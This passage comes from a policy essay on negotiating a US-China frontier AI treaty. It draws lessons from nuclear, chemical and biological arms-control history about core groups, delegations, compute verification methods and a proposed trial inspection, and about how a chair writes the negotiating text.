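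The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963 and signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October, less than three months after the first meeting. By 2003 it had 124 parties, though only the original three had helped write it. Most of the others had no nuclear weapons to test, so they gave up very little by joining.

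France and China refused to join. France went on testing above ground until 1974, and China until 1980. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev was seeking as many signatures as possible to isolate China. If so, the pressure failed, since China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The three powers had also left out underground testing, the hardest part of the problem. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and such testing continued for another three decades.

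Later members of the Partial Test Ban Treaty could not change it on their own, because any amendment needs a majority of the parties that includes all three original powers. When non-aligned states convened a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States opposed the amendment and it failed. A core group for AI might be tempted to give itself a similar veto, which would suit an AI treaty poorly because its technical thresholds go out of date within a few years.

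### Two powers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much more of outsiders, because states without nuclear weapons would give up the right to acquire them while five states kept their weapons. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the two groups. The talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. The committee had eight non-aligned members and five from each Cold War alliance, although France never took its seat.

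In 1965 the two chairs submitted rival drafts, which differed mainly over whether NATO could share control of nuclear weapons with allies such as West Germany. They settled that question privately, mostly in late 1966. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank because the chairs still disagreed about it. Other governments then had about ten months to seek changes.

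| Article of the final treaty | Drafts of August 1967 | Text of June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| I and II: no transfer or acquisition of weapons | Full text | Essentially the same |
| III: inspections | Blank | Non-nuclear states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, under agreements they make alone or jointly |
| IV: civil nuclear energy | A right to use it | Adds a duty to share equipment, materials and information, with regard to the needs of developing areas |
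| V: peaceful explosions | No article | Non-nuclear states will receive any benefits |
| VI: disarmament | No article | All parties will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| VII: regional zones | No article | Regions may ban nuclear weapons by treaty |
| VIII: reviews | One conference after five years | Further conferences possible every five years |
| X: duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision on extension |

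Several of these changes were substantial. Mexico proposed turning the preamble's language on disarmament into an obligation, and Sweden had the words "at an early date" added to the aim of ending the arms race. Italy objected to being bound permanently, which led to the 25-year term. The joint agreements in Article III met the concerns of West European states that already had their own inspectorate, Euratom. The treaty exempted nuclear powers from inspection, but the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open their civil plants to inspectors. The General Assembly obtained stronger wording on equipment and developing areas in the last weeks.

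Articles I and II, which contain the central bargain, hardly changed. The two chairs refused to put disarmament measures or dates into Article VI. Non-nuclear states that wanted protection against nuclear attack received a Security Council resolution outside the treaty. Brazil wanted the right to carry out its own peaceful nuclear explosions but didn't get it.

On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly commended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and India, Brazil, Argentina and France were among those that abstained. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. It now has about 190 parties, so judged by ratification it eventually gained a great deal of legitimacy, although China and France joined only in 1992 and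 Brazil in 1998.

The resentment has also lasted. India called the treaty discriminatory, never signed it, and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Many non-nuclear parties complain that they have kept their commitments while the nuclear powers have treated Article VI as only an aspiration. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

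The 1967 drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treated outsiders better than the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which other governments received as a finished text. In 1967 they saw a full draft while parts of it could still change, and three new articles resulted. But those governments mostly gained promises about the future, while their own duties took effect at once. A frontier AI treaty could easily repeat this if states without an AI industry accepted immediate limits on training in exchange for technology that the leading states would share later. It would help to start the first transfers and the first limits on the same date.

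### Three possible groups for frontier AI

The United States and China are the smallest core group that could produce anything useful. They host about 90% of the known computing power and most of the leading developers. Each government can order its own developers to report or stop a training run, and the two could exchange incident warnings without anyone else's help. MIRI proposes that they begin with a joint commitment not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

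The United States and China cannot make the limits last on their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025 and depend on how one measures the gap between models. The two countries also don't directly control chip production, which depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Britain, France, Japan and India would object to a text that regulated their developers without consulting them. Trump's allies might also object to giving a rival a say over American companies.

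A group of eight could fill the gap in control over hardware by adding, for example, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply chip-making machines, materials and memory, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, where companies are building large data centres. Such a group could record new chips as factories ship them and inspect many of the places where they end up. It still couldn't find every chip already sold, or recall a model that anyone can download. A developer in a ninth country could also keep training models on hardware it owned before the treaty.

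China would object most to this group. The Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales of chip-making equipment to Chinese firms, so Beijing would see a group of supplier states as an extension of American export controls. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to agree to every decision would partly address this objection. Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with "specific leverage over AI development" to their two-member council, but warn that the agreement becomes harder to update as more members have to approve each change. The extra states might therefore negotiate the text and the inspection rules without each receiving a permanent veto.

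Leaving Taiwan out of the eight is a problem, but fisheries treaties offer one way round it. The convention on Pacific tuna stocks lets Taiwan take part as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei, and China belongs to the same commission. Taiwan could similarly join an AI treaty as a "producing entity" and accept inspections of its chip factories without being recognised as a state. China might refuse, though, because it cares far more about chips than about fisheries.

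A group of about twenty would add the larger European states and governments chosen partly for regional balance, such as Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, Indonesia and Singapore. This would bring in most of the big markets for AI and several countries that expect to suffer from it without producing it. But most of the new members host few large clusters, so they would add little to enforcement. They would mainly raise the wider world's objections while the text could still change, much as Mexico and Sweden did in Geneva.

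Choosing the twenty would be difficult. Falkner tried to identify the relevant states for climate talks by listing the top ten in each of emissions, economic output and population. Only China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India appeared on all three lists, while another twelve countries appeared on one or two. Rankings of importance in AI would differ at least as much. The Gulf states, for example, rank above Nigeria by compute but below it by population. Argentina would ask why Brazil had a seat, and the United States would probably say that twenty governments were too many to trust with details of its companies' models.

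Which states should negotiate first depends on the obligation. Two states are enough for an agreement to warn each other of incidents and give notice of training runs. For limits on chips, the states that supply them need to be present before the inspection rules are settled, because inspection starts at their factories. The twenty states would be most useful once a complete draft exists but before the two largest powers have publicly committed to every line of it.

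### Who sits in each delegation

A group of the right states can still fail if those states send the wrong people. This seems to have happened at the US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024, which drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the American team consisted of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

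The mismatch may have been a symptom of differing aims as much as a cause of difficulty. A government that sends diplomats to a technical meeting may want a political conversation, and better coordination over the guest list wouldn't change that. During the Moscow talks, American delegates telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew who were experts on underground tests, but got no answer, recalled Carl Kaysen, a member of the delegation. The experts' absence was one more sign that Moscow would not discuss a complete ban. Exchanging names and job titles a few weeks before a meeting would therefore help each side judge what the other intends to discuss.

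Before the 2026 talks, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership. MacCarthy and Schonander advised Washington to match his rank and also send qualified technical experts. Triolo, whom they quote, thought political weight would help only if both sides also brought people who understood cyber operations, intelligence and the work of AI labs. Bessent and He Lifeng, who took charge, are senior enough to make commitments but would need others' help to judge whether a proposed test of a model would work.

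Harriman's 1963 delegation is a reasonable model. He had the president's confidence, and his six companions included the ambassador, a White House aide, lawyers from the Pentagon and the disarmament agency, and a chemist. For AI, each side would want a leader who can reach the president, a treaty lawyer, an evaluator from a government testing institute, an engineer who knows data centres, and an intelligence officer who can say what the country could detect. The American side would also need someone who could predict the Senate's reaction.

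The role of company staff is harder to decide. They know the most about frontier models, but their employers have a financial interest in the outcome and may not want foreign officials to learn how their systems work. It is probably best to keep company staff available outside the room and let the government's own experts decide what to ask them.

### Signs that a group is too small or too large

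A core group is too small if its draft depends on a factory, data centre or company in a country that isn't represented, or if an outsider could exceed the treaty's limits within its first few years. It is also too small if its members keep breaking off to consult absent governments, as happened in Moscow over the non-aggression pact. If outside states ask only for additions when the text later goes out for comment, the group may have judged their interests fairly well. If they reject the central duties, the group probably left out somebody whose consent it needed.

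One sign that a negotiating group is too large is that delegates read prepared statements to each other while the bargaining moves to a smaller meeting that nobody has authorised, as it did in Copenhagen. Another is that a member could leave without weakening the treaty's enforcement or its acceptance outside the group.

A draft treaty that loses duties from one session to the next is harder to interpret, because either a large group or a single unwilling power can cause the losses. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, a climate and energy club that the Bush administration launched in 2005, had only seven members, but Falkner reports that it disbanded after five years with little discernible effect on emissions. He blames a lack of political will. Negotiators should therefore check which states want the deletions. If the requests come mainly from the United States or China, shrinking the group will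 not help.

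## Preparing verification before the political bargaining

Even a core group with the right members will refuse limits that its members cannot check on each other. Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because China won't shows the difficulty. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that reliable checks can break this kind of deadlock. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which followed the development of new missile verification methods.

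Ways to verify compliance take years to develop, so the work has to start before the bargaining. Negotiators don't know which limits they can safely offer until somebody has tested how to verify them. Few states can do much of this work, because it takes engineers who know how large computing clusters run and how an operator might disguise what a cluster is doing. Other states must either trust the results or find a way to take part in the tests.

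Preparation usually has five steps. Scientists meet unofficially, governments appoint an expert group, the experts run joint experiments, inspectors rehearse at real sites, and lawyers turn the results into a draft annex to the treaty.

### Unofficial talks

Unofficial talks are inexpensive and can begin while governments are barely speaking. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side could place seismometers near the other's nuclear test site. Within about two months, American scientists had instruments running in Kazakhstan. The US government was not a party to the agreement, but it could no longer assume that the Soviet government would keep foreign monitors away from its test site.

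*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives advice for similar meetings between American and Chinese AI researchers. It recommends inviting people who speak only for themselves, meeting somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland, and not disclosing who said what. It warns that officials could accuse participants of conducting their own foreign policy, and that engineers could reveal how to build more powerful systems. To reduce the second risk, it suggests guidelines against sharing technical specifics.

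That rule suits a discussion of general dangers, but people designing an inspection need to know how a cluster is wired and what its chips record. They could probably avoid this problem by using older hardware and published models. Harack and colleagues note that scientists at a 2024 dialogue in Venice, including the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, at least highlighted the need for AI verification.

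### Official expert groups and joint experiments

Official experts can use classified data and government sites, but their governments also give them instructions. Both were true of the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada and from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania discussed how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations, about ten ships, air-sampling flights, and inspections at the sites of suspicious tremors. They expected it to detect explosions down to about five kilotons. The day after the conference ended, the United States and Britain proposed treaty talks, which opened on 31 October.

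The agreement soon broke down. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1957 test in Nevada. More tests there in autumn 1958 showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the Americans presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side accused them of reopening a settled question. The number of stations was also partly a political compromise between the Americans, who had started at about 650, and the Soviets, who had started at 100 to 110. Ministers therefore received a bargain that looked like a scientific finding, and they had no procedure for revising it.

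The Group of Scientific Experts avoided some of these mistakes. The disarmament conference in Geneva created it in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data that could reveal underground nuclear tests. Under its terms of reference, the group could not judge whether the system would be good enough for a treaty, which kept the most political question out of its meetings. It held a trial with 37 countries in 1984 and another with 34 in 1991. From January 1995 it ran a prototype of the whole system, with a data centre near Washington.

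Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in Geneva only in 1994, eighteen years after the group's creation. The negotiators based much of the treaty's seismic network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations on the group's earlier work. Sweden and Norway, which had no nuclear weapons, provided much of the group's leadership, so smaller states can influence verification if they bring expertise.

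The United States and the Soviet Union also tested their methods on each other's nuclear explosions, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans preferred to estimate an explosion's size using a buried cable that the blast crushed, while the Soviets preferred seismometers. The experiment let the two governments compare the methods on the same explosions. In June 1990 they signed new verification protocols to two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests, and both treaties entered into force that December.

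No official group of this kind exists for AI. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the US-China incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Those staff could start an expert group. They should report what each verification method can detect, leave ministers to decide how much detection is enough, and set a date for revising their findings.

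### Why chemical inspections succeeded and biological ones failed

The Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations went through all five steps, though not strictly in order. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any site at any time. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections and showed foreign diplomats its chemical munitions at Shikhany. In September 1989, in Wyoming, the two governments agreed to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's facilities. Both had large stocks to account for, with about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents in the Soviet Union and about 30,000 in the United States.

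From 1988, more than a dozen governments rehearsed inspections at chemical plants in their own countries. Britain also practised challenge inspections at its military sites. These rehearsals helped produce "managed access", which lets a host cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random, provided the host makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in other ways.

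The chemical industry also took part. Officials and company representatives from more than sixty countries met in Canberra in September 1989, and chemical firms helped work out routine inspections that would protect their trade secrets. The firms had a commercial reason to cooperate, because they didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas.

The rehearsals also made governments less ambitious. By 1991 the United States had dropped its demand for access anywhere at any time, partly because it would have had to open its own secret sites. The final text lets a host keep challenge inspectors outside the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Negotiators finished the convention in September 1992, and it entered into force in April 1997. By July 2023 its parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. But no state has requested a challenge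 inspection, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts assessed 21 possible verification measures. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in January 1995, and in spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected both the text and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would endanger biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. The other states stopped negotiating soon afterwards.

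Better preparation can't be the whole explanation. The biological negotiators had an expert group and six years of talks, and several governments had run practice visits to laboratories and drug factories. But they never had a working equivalent of the Wyoming agreement. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit each other's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely because Russia wouldn't open its military laboratories.

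Politics differed too. The 1991 Gulf War and the end of the Cold War helped the chemical treaty, while the Bush administration that took office in 2001 distrusted arms control treaties. That administration was not solely responsible for the protocol's failure, since American agencies already had serious doubts about it under President Clinton.

The most important difference was probably what inspectors had to look for. A chemical arsenal fills warehouses, and making one requires tonnes of particular ingredients. A biological weapon can start from a vial, grow in equipment that also makes vaccines, and leave little trace once someone cleans the tank. This also helps explain why the two industries had different attitudes, since drug companies risked exposing their secrets to inspections that would probably miss a determined cheat. Two cases are too few to separate this physical difference from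 the politics.

Frontier AI has features of both. Inspectors can count chips much as they counted shells, but model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit on portable drives and are easy to copy. Research ideas are even harder to trace. A treaty on large data centres would therefore resemble the chemical convention, while one that also restricted algorithms would share many of the biological protocol's problems.

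### What inspectors could check in AI today

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is and that no undeclared work is happening at known or hidden data centres. Six largely independent methods could contribute. One relies on security features inside chips, two use external devices to record network traffic or electrical signals, and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). Only the last three are nearly ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

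Harack and colleagues similarly consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today but expect them to be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chip might take only months to design and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to reach enough machines.

| Method | What it checks | State in late 2026 | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
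| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any rule | Usable now, but unreliable if staff are loyal or afraid | Whatever the employee knows |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips | Usable now | Layout and security of the site |
| Site power metering | Overall scale of computing | Usable now, but coarse | How busy the site is |
| Signal-delay location | Roughly where a chip is | Close to usable | Location of undisclosed sites |
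| Electrical sensors on chips | Whether a chip is doing undeclared work | Laboratory prototype | Type and timing of the work |
| Network recorders | Data entering, leaving or moving within a cluster | Designs and a pilot | The data itself, if protection fails |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the run matches its declaration | Small prototypes | Code, training data and weights, if the replay computer leaks |
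| Meters inside chips | Amount of calculation performed | No working prototype | Potentially anything on the chip, if the meter hides a back door |

Of the technical solutions, verifying a chip's location is the closest to practical. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

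The method might reveal only a chip's general location, which would make it less threatening to the host. But as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method also can't find chips that were never registered, so states would have to rely on factory records and intelligence agencies for those.

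Checking what a data centre does with its chips is harder. Power meters can show that a site is running at full capacity, but a climate simulation may use as much electricity as a training run. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based methods raise false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since measured this on one NVIDIA H200, with a sensor clamped to its power supply. A program learned the electrical pattern of permitted activity, mainly answering users' queries or sitting idle, and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the queries, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

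This is a good result from a very small test. The model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat the detector. Kimpson also left out a form of diluted fine-tuning that cut detection to 43% in one earlier study of a different detector.

The recordings of permitted work are a weak point as well. Inspectors make them on the host's own chips, and a host could secretly train a model at the same time. When just 90 seconds of training was added to the recordings that set the alarm level, the program completely missed training that used the most difficult disguise. It still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the tampering.

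Inspectors could verify a declared training run by repeating short sections of it. The developer saves the model's state at intervals and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each saved file. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents but would no longer match if the developer changed the file. Inspectors later choose some sections, recompute them and compare the results with the developer's. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this for selected model layers and training steps, inside a protected area of a processor. A mathematical proof of the whole run would be stronger, but according to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

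Replaying a run is useful only if the developer has declared it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks. The device is still a schematic design. Amodo, a hardware company that also supplied the equipment for Kimpson's experiment, describes more practical work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot that combines network recording with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitors and publishes the failures as well.

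Every method of closely inspecting a training run creates a point where secrets can leak. Harack and colleagues propose running the final checks in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer's files would enter encrypted, and only the results of the checks would leave. The idea is attractive, but the United States and China would have to agree on the building, the guards and every piece of hardware. They would also be putting some of their most valuable files in one place.

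### A joint trial inspection of two data centres

Suppose the United States and China each offer a commercial data centre with 10,000 chips, far from any military site. For two weeks, each centre answers users' queries and carries out one agreed training run on public data, and its operator declares that it is doing nothing else. Each government sends a team of about a dozen people to the other's site. The two sides agree on the tests and the passing marks in advance.

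| What the teams measure | Who sees it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, against a declared list | Visitors see racks and serial numbers, while the host covers screens | All 300 randomly chosen chips match, and a walk through every hall finds no others |
| Electricity use | Both teams see hourly totals | Within 5% of the amount predicted from the declared work |
| Electrical signals from 50 chips | A sealed computer keeps the recordings, and both teams see only the alarms | The monitor catches all 60 hidden training episodes, with at most ten false alarms a day |
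| Sections of the agreed training run | A jointly guarded computer replays them, and both teams see only whether they match | Genuine sections match and deliberately altered ones don't |
| Everything the visitors plan to take home | The host's engineers examine it first | They can't work out the design of the host's models or identify its customers |

Checking 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy if 1% of the list were false. It would not reveal chips left off the list, so the visitors also need to walk through every hall. Electricity readings are too coarse to replace the walk-through, because a 5% error at a site this size could hide about 500 chips. At the speed assumed for MIRI's chip limit, 500 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

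The test uses 60 hidden episodes partly because a detector that misses one in twenty would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. Specialists from the visiting country should design the disguises, because they are the ones worried about being cheated, and the host should run them at times the monitoring team doesn't know. Some disguises should closely resemble the permitted work. The teams should also record the permitted work together on several days, because when Kimpson's experiment relied on a recording from a single session, 29% of the same work was flagged on other days.

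The most likely failure is too many false alarms. If Kimpson's one alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, 50 chips would produce about 136 a day, far above the limit of ten. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, so the trial would have to measure it. If the rate were that high, engineers would have to improve the detector or find a way to clear alarms automatically before anyone used the detector on 10,000 chips.

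Each team would report the results from both sites to its own government, and the two governments would give other states the methods and scores but not the site details. The owners of the data centres could ask for trade secrets to be removed but could not change a score. A failed test would not count as a violation, since the tests are meant to find faults while they are still easy to fix.

The two hosts would start from different legal positions. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. This doesn't give foreign inspectors any rights, but Beijing could more easily order a company to cooperate, while Washington would probably need one to volunteer. The sites might also use different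 chips, which is one reason to record permitted work on each host's own hardware.

Lawyers could draft the verification annex from the test results. It would list the approved equipment, the notice that inspectors must give, what a host may cover, and how the parties resolve an alarm. Where a test failed, the annex should leave the procedure blank or drop the duty that depended on it. Even a fully successful trial would apply only to declared sites, so the annex would also need rules for investigating suspected hidden sites.

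### When technical talks replace decisions

Governments that don't want a treaty can use technical talks to avoid deciding anything, sending experts to meetings for years and calling it progress. The Group of Scientific Experts met for eighteen years before test-ban negotiations opened in Geneva, and the biological weapons experts and negotiators worked for nine years without reaching agreement. Negotiators on AI may not have that much time. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", which makes it more tempting to prolong the technical talks.

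But the delay in these cases came mainly from governments that hadn't decided what they would do if the experts succeeded, not from the seismologists. The Reagan administration didn't want a comprehensive ban and would probably have opposed one even if there had been no expert group. When governments changed their minds, they had a tested system to use. The 1958 conference even sped up progress at first, since treaty talks opened ten weeks after it ended.

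The two governments could therefore make that decision before a trial starts. They might agree, for example, that if both data centres pass, they will open negotiations within six months on notice of training runs or publish their reasons for not doing so. This would not bind either to accept a treaty. A government that refused even this would probably not have negotiated seriously after a successful trial either, and the other would learn of the refusal before spending years on the tests.

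## Writing and controlling the negotiating text

Even with a mandate and tested inspection methods, negotiators need a draft treaty to work from. It matters who writes it, because delegations spend most of their time arguing about wording that is already in the draft.

### Three ways to produce a draft

The quickest way to produce a negotiating text is for a core group of states to draft one and submit it to the others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. A small group can write a coherent draft in weeks, and the states whose consent matters most already support it. Other states have to argue for each change from outside the group. They may also object to the process, whatever the draft contains, as many did when a Danish draft leaked at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009.

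States can instead build a rolling text from their own proposals. The secretariat compiles the proposals and puts square brackets around any disputed words. Every government can find its position in the draft, which helps legitimacy, and outsiders can see where the disagreements are, which helps transparency. But the process is slow because any delegation can add brackets freely, and removing them usually takes a concession. After the fourth session of the plastics treaty talks, in April 2024, the rolling text had more than 70 pages and thousands of brackets.

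A chair's text is a draft in which the person presiding over the negotiation replaces the competing versions of each article with a single one. Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, notes that such a text has no official status and commits nobody. It still moves states away from their starting positions, and he expects it to substantially influence the final agreement. Chairs often produce their own text once a rolling text has become unmanageable, as the chair of the nuclear test-ban talks did in 1996.

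### From permission to revision

A chair needs permission before writing a negotiating text. The plenary can ask for one, or the chair can announce a plan to write it and proceed if no one objects. It helps to record which articles the chair will cover, when the text is due, and whether delegations can still propose alternatives afterwards. A chair who skips this step gives unhappy delegations a procedural reason to refuse the text, which is easier to defend in public than a substantive one.

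The chair next holds private consultations, meeting delegations one at a time to ask what they most need and what they could tolerate. Delegations tend to be more candid here than in plenary because their rivals aren't listening. The chair can also test a possible compromise, for example by asking whether a delegation would accept seven days' notice if the others did. The delegation can say yes without making an offer that its opponents could take without giving anything in return.

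The chair then releases the text on their own responsibility, normally with a note that nobody has agreed to it. This gives governments some political cover, because a minister can tell the legislature that the government never proposed a concession and only accepted the chair's compromise.

In the readings that follow, delegations go through the draft article by article. The chair should collect reactions before changing anything, since inserting every amendment immediately would turn the draft back into a rolling text. The chair then decides which objections justify a new version. Delegations will suspect favouritism at this stage, so they should agree before the first revision on how much support a change needs.

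### What gives a chair power

Governments guard their authority closely, but they give a chair much of it. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains this by the information that states hide from each other. Suppose one state publicly refuses to give any advance notice of training runs but would accept up to ten days. Another demands 30 days but would settle for five. Their public positions don't overlap, but a chair who knows both limits can see that both states would accept any period from five to ten days.

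Tallberg identifies two sources of a chair's power, private information and control of procedure. Chairs know the parties' limits, and they build up expertise in the subject and the rules, often with the secretariat's help. They can also usually decide the order of issues, how often delegations meet and in what size of group, and whether to work from rival proposals or a single text. During meetings, the chair chooses who speaks and sums up what the delegations have agreed.

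These powers make bias possible. In the example, the chair could propose five days or ten and get agreement either way, and Tallberg expects chairs to pick whatever is closest to their own preference. The chair has less room to do this under consensus, where any state can refuse, than under majority voting. Under the voting rule in the sample mandate, a chair would need the support of the United States and China but not of every other state, so any bias would probably run against smaller states.

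Tallberg also describes a rival theory, in which chairs mostly try to be impartial because others expect it of them, and lose influence once they seem to take sides. He doesn't test either theory in the article. Blavoukos and Bourantonis add that a chair's room for manoeuvre depends on the mandate as well as on resources and decision rules.

States can choose a chair in three ways. They can rotate the job, which makes some bias tolerable because every government gets a turn, but an 18-month negotiation is too short for rotation to work. They can appoint an international official, who is less likely to favour one government but may favour the organisation's own aims. Or they can elect a delegate, preferably from a country with moderate or weak interests in the subject.

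Electing the chair seems best for frontier AI negotiations, provided that the United States and China can each reject a candidate. A diplomat from a country without a frontier AI industry would have less reason to favour either side but would depend heavily on technical advice, so governments should consider who staffs the secretariat almost as carefully as who chairs. Co-chairs from rival sides could watch each other, but they could write only what both accepted, which is why the 1967 drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the inspections article blank.

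### The Law of the Sea conference

Much of this method comes from the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in December 1973 and adopted a convention in 1982. The conference grew out of a 1967 proposal by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, to reserve the deep seabed for peaceful purposes and use its resources for the benefit of mankind. By the time delegates met, the agenda covered nearly every use of the sea. Delegates at two earlier conferences, in 1958 and 1960, had failed to agree even on how far territorial waters extended.

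The conference treated these subjects as a package deal. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits. Coastal states wanted control over fish and oil within 200 miles of their shores. Developing countries wanted a share of the metals on the deep seabed, which only a few rich countries could hope to mine. Each group could accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another, but only if no state could later accept just the parts it liked. States therefore agreed to allow reservations only where an article expressly permitted them.

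A "gentleman's agreement" committed delegates to seek consensus and not to vote on substance until they had exhausted all efforts to reach it. They could declare those efforts exhausted only with the support of two thirds of the states voting, including a majority of the states taking part in the session.

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea began without a draft, unlike earlier UN conferences of its kind, according to an anniversary account from the United Nations (2014). Buzan explains that governments had considered the subject too political to leave to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. By the Geneva session of spring 1975, they had many competing proposals. Lake reports in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* that after six weeks of deadlock, delegates turned to the chairmen of the three main committees.

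On 18 April 1975, the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea asked the chairman of each committee to write a single text on that committee's subjects. The first part of the *Informal Single Negotiating Text* is dated 7 May, nineteen days later. In a note at the front, the conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe, called the text a "procedural device" and stressed that delegations could still submit amendments or new proposals.

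The chairmen had no instructions on substance, though, so their choices mattered. Paul Engo of Cameroon chaired the committee on the deep seabed. Under his text, a new international authority would mine the seabed itself or through contracts and joint ventures that it controlled. This was close to what developing countries wanted, whereas industrial countries wanted licences for their own companies. The industrial countries now had to argue against a draft that contained their opponents' main demand.

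The text went through several versions before the vote, which the United Nations (1982) lists in the conference's Final Act.

| Date | Version | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 1975 | Single negotiating text | One set of articles in place of rival proposals |
| May 1976 | Revised single text | The chairmen's changes after a general debate |
| July 1977 | Composite text | All the parts merged into one document |
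| April 1979 | First revision | Changes under a new rule on how much support they needed |
| April 1980 | Second revision | Further changes after another round of reports from the negotiating groups |
| Summer 1980 | "Draft Convention (Informal Text)" | The title of a treaty, though still informal |
| August 1981 | Official draft convention | The conference's own draft |
| April 1982 | Final convention | Last changes, followed by a vote |

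The 1977 version nearly wrecked the process. Jens Evensen of Norway had spent weeks leading open discussions on seabed mining and had come close to a compromise. Engo then privately changed the result in favour of the developing countries. The chief American negotiator, Elliot Richardson, called the seabed articles fundamentally unacceptable and condemned the way Engo had produced them. In a United Nations memorandum accompanying the text, the conference's president admitted to sacrificing the "niceties of draftmanship" to finish in time.

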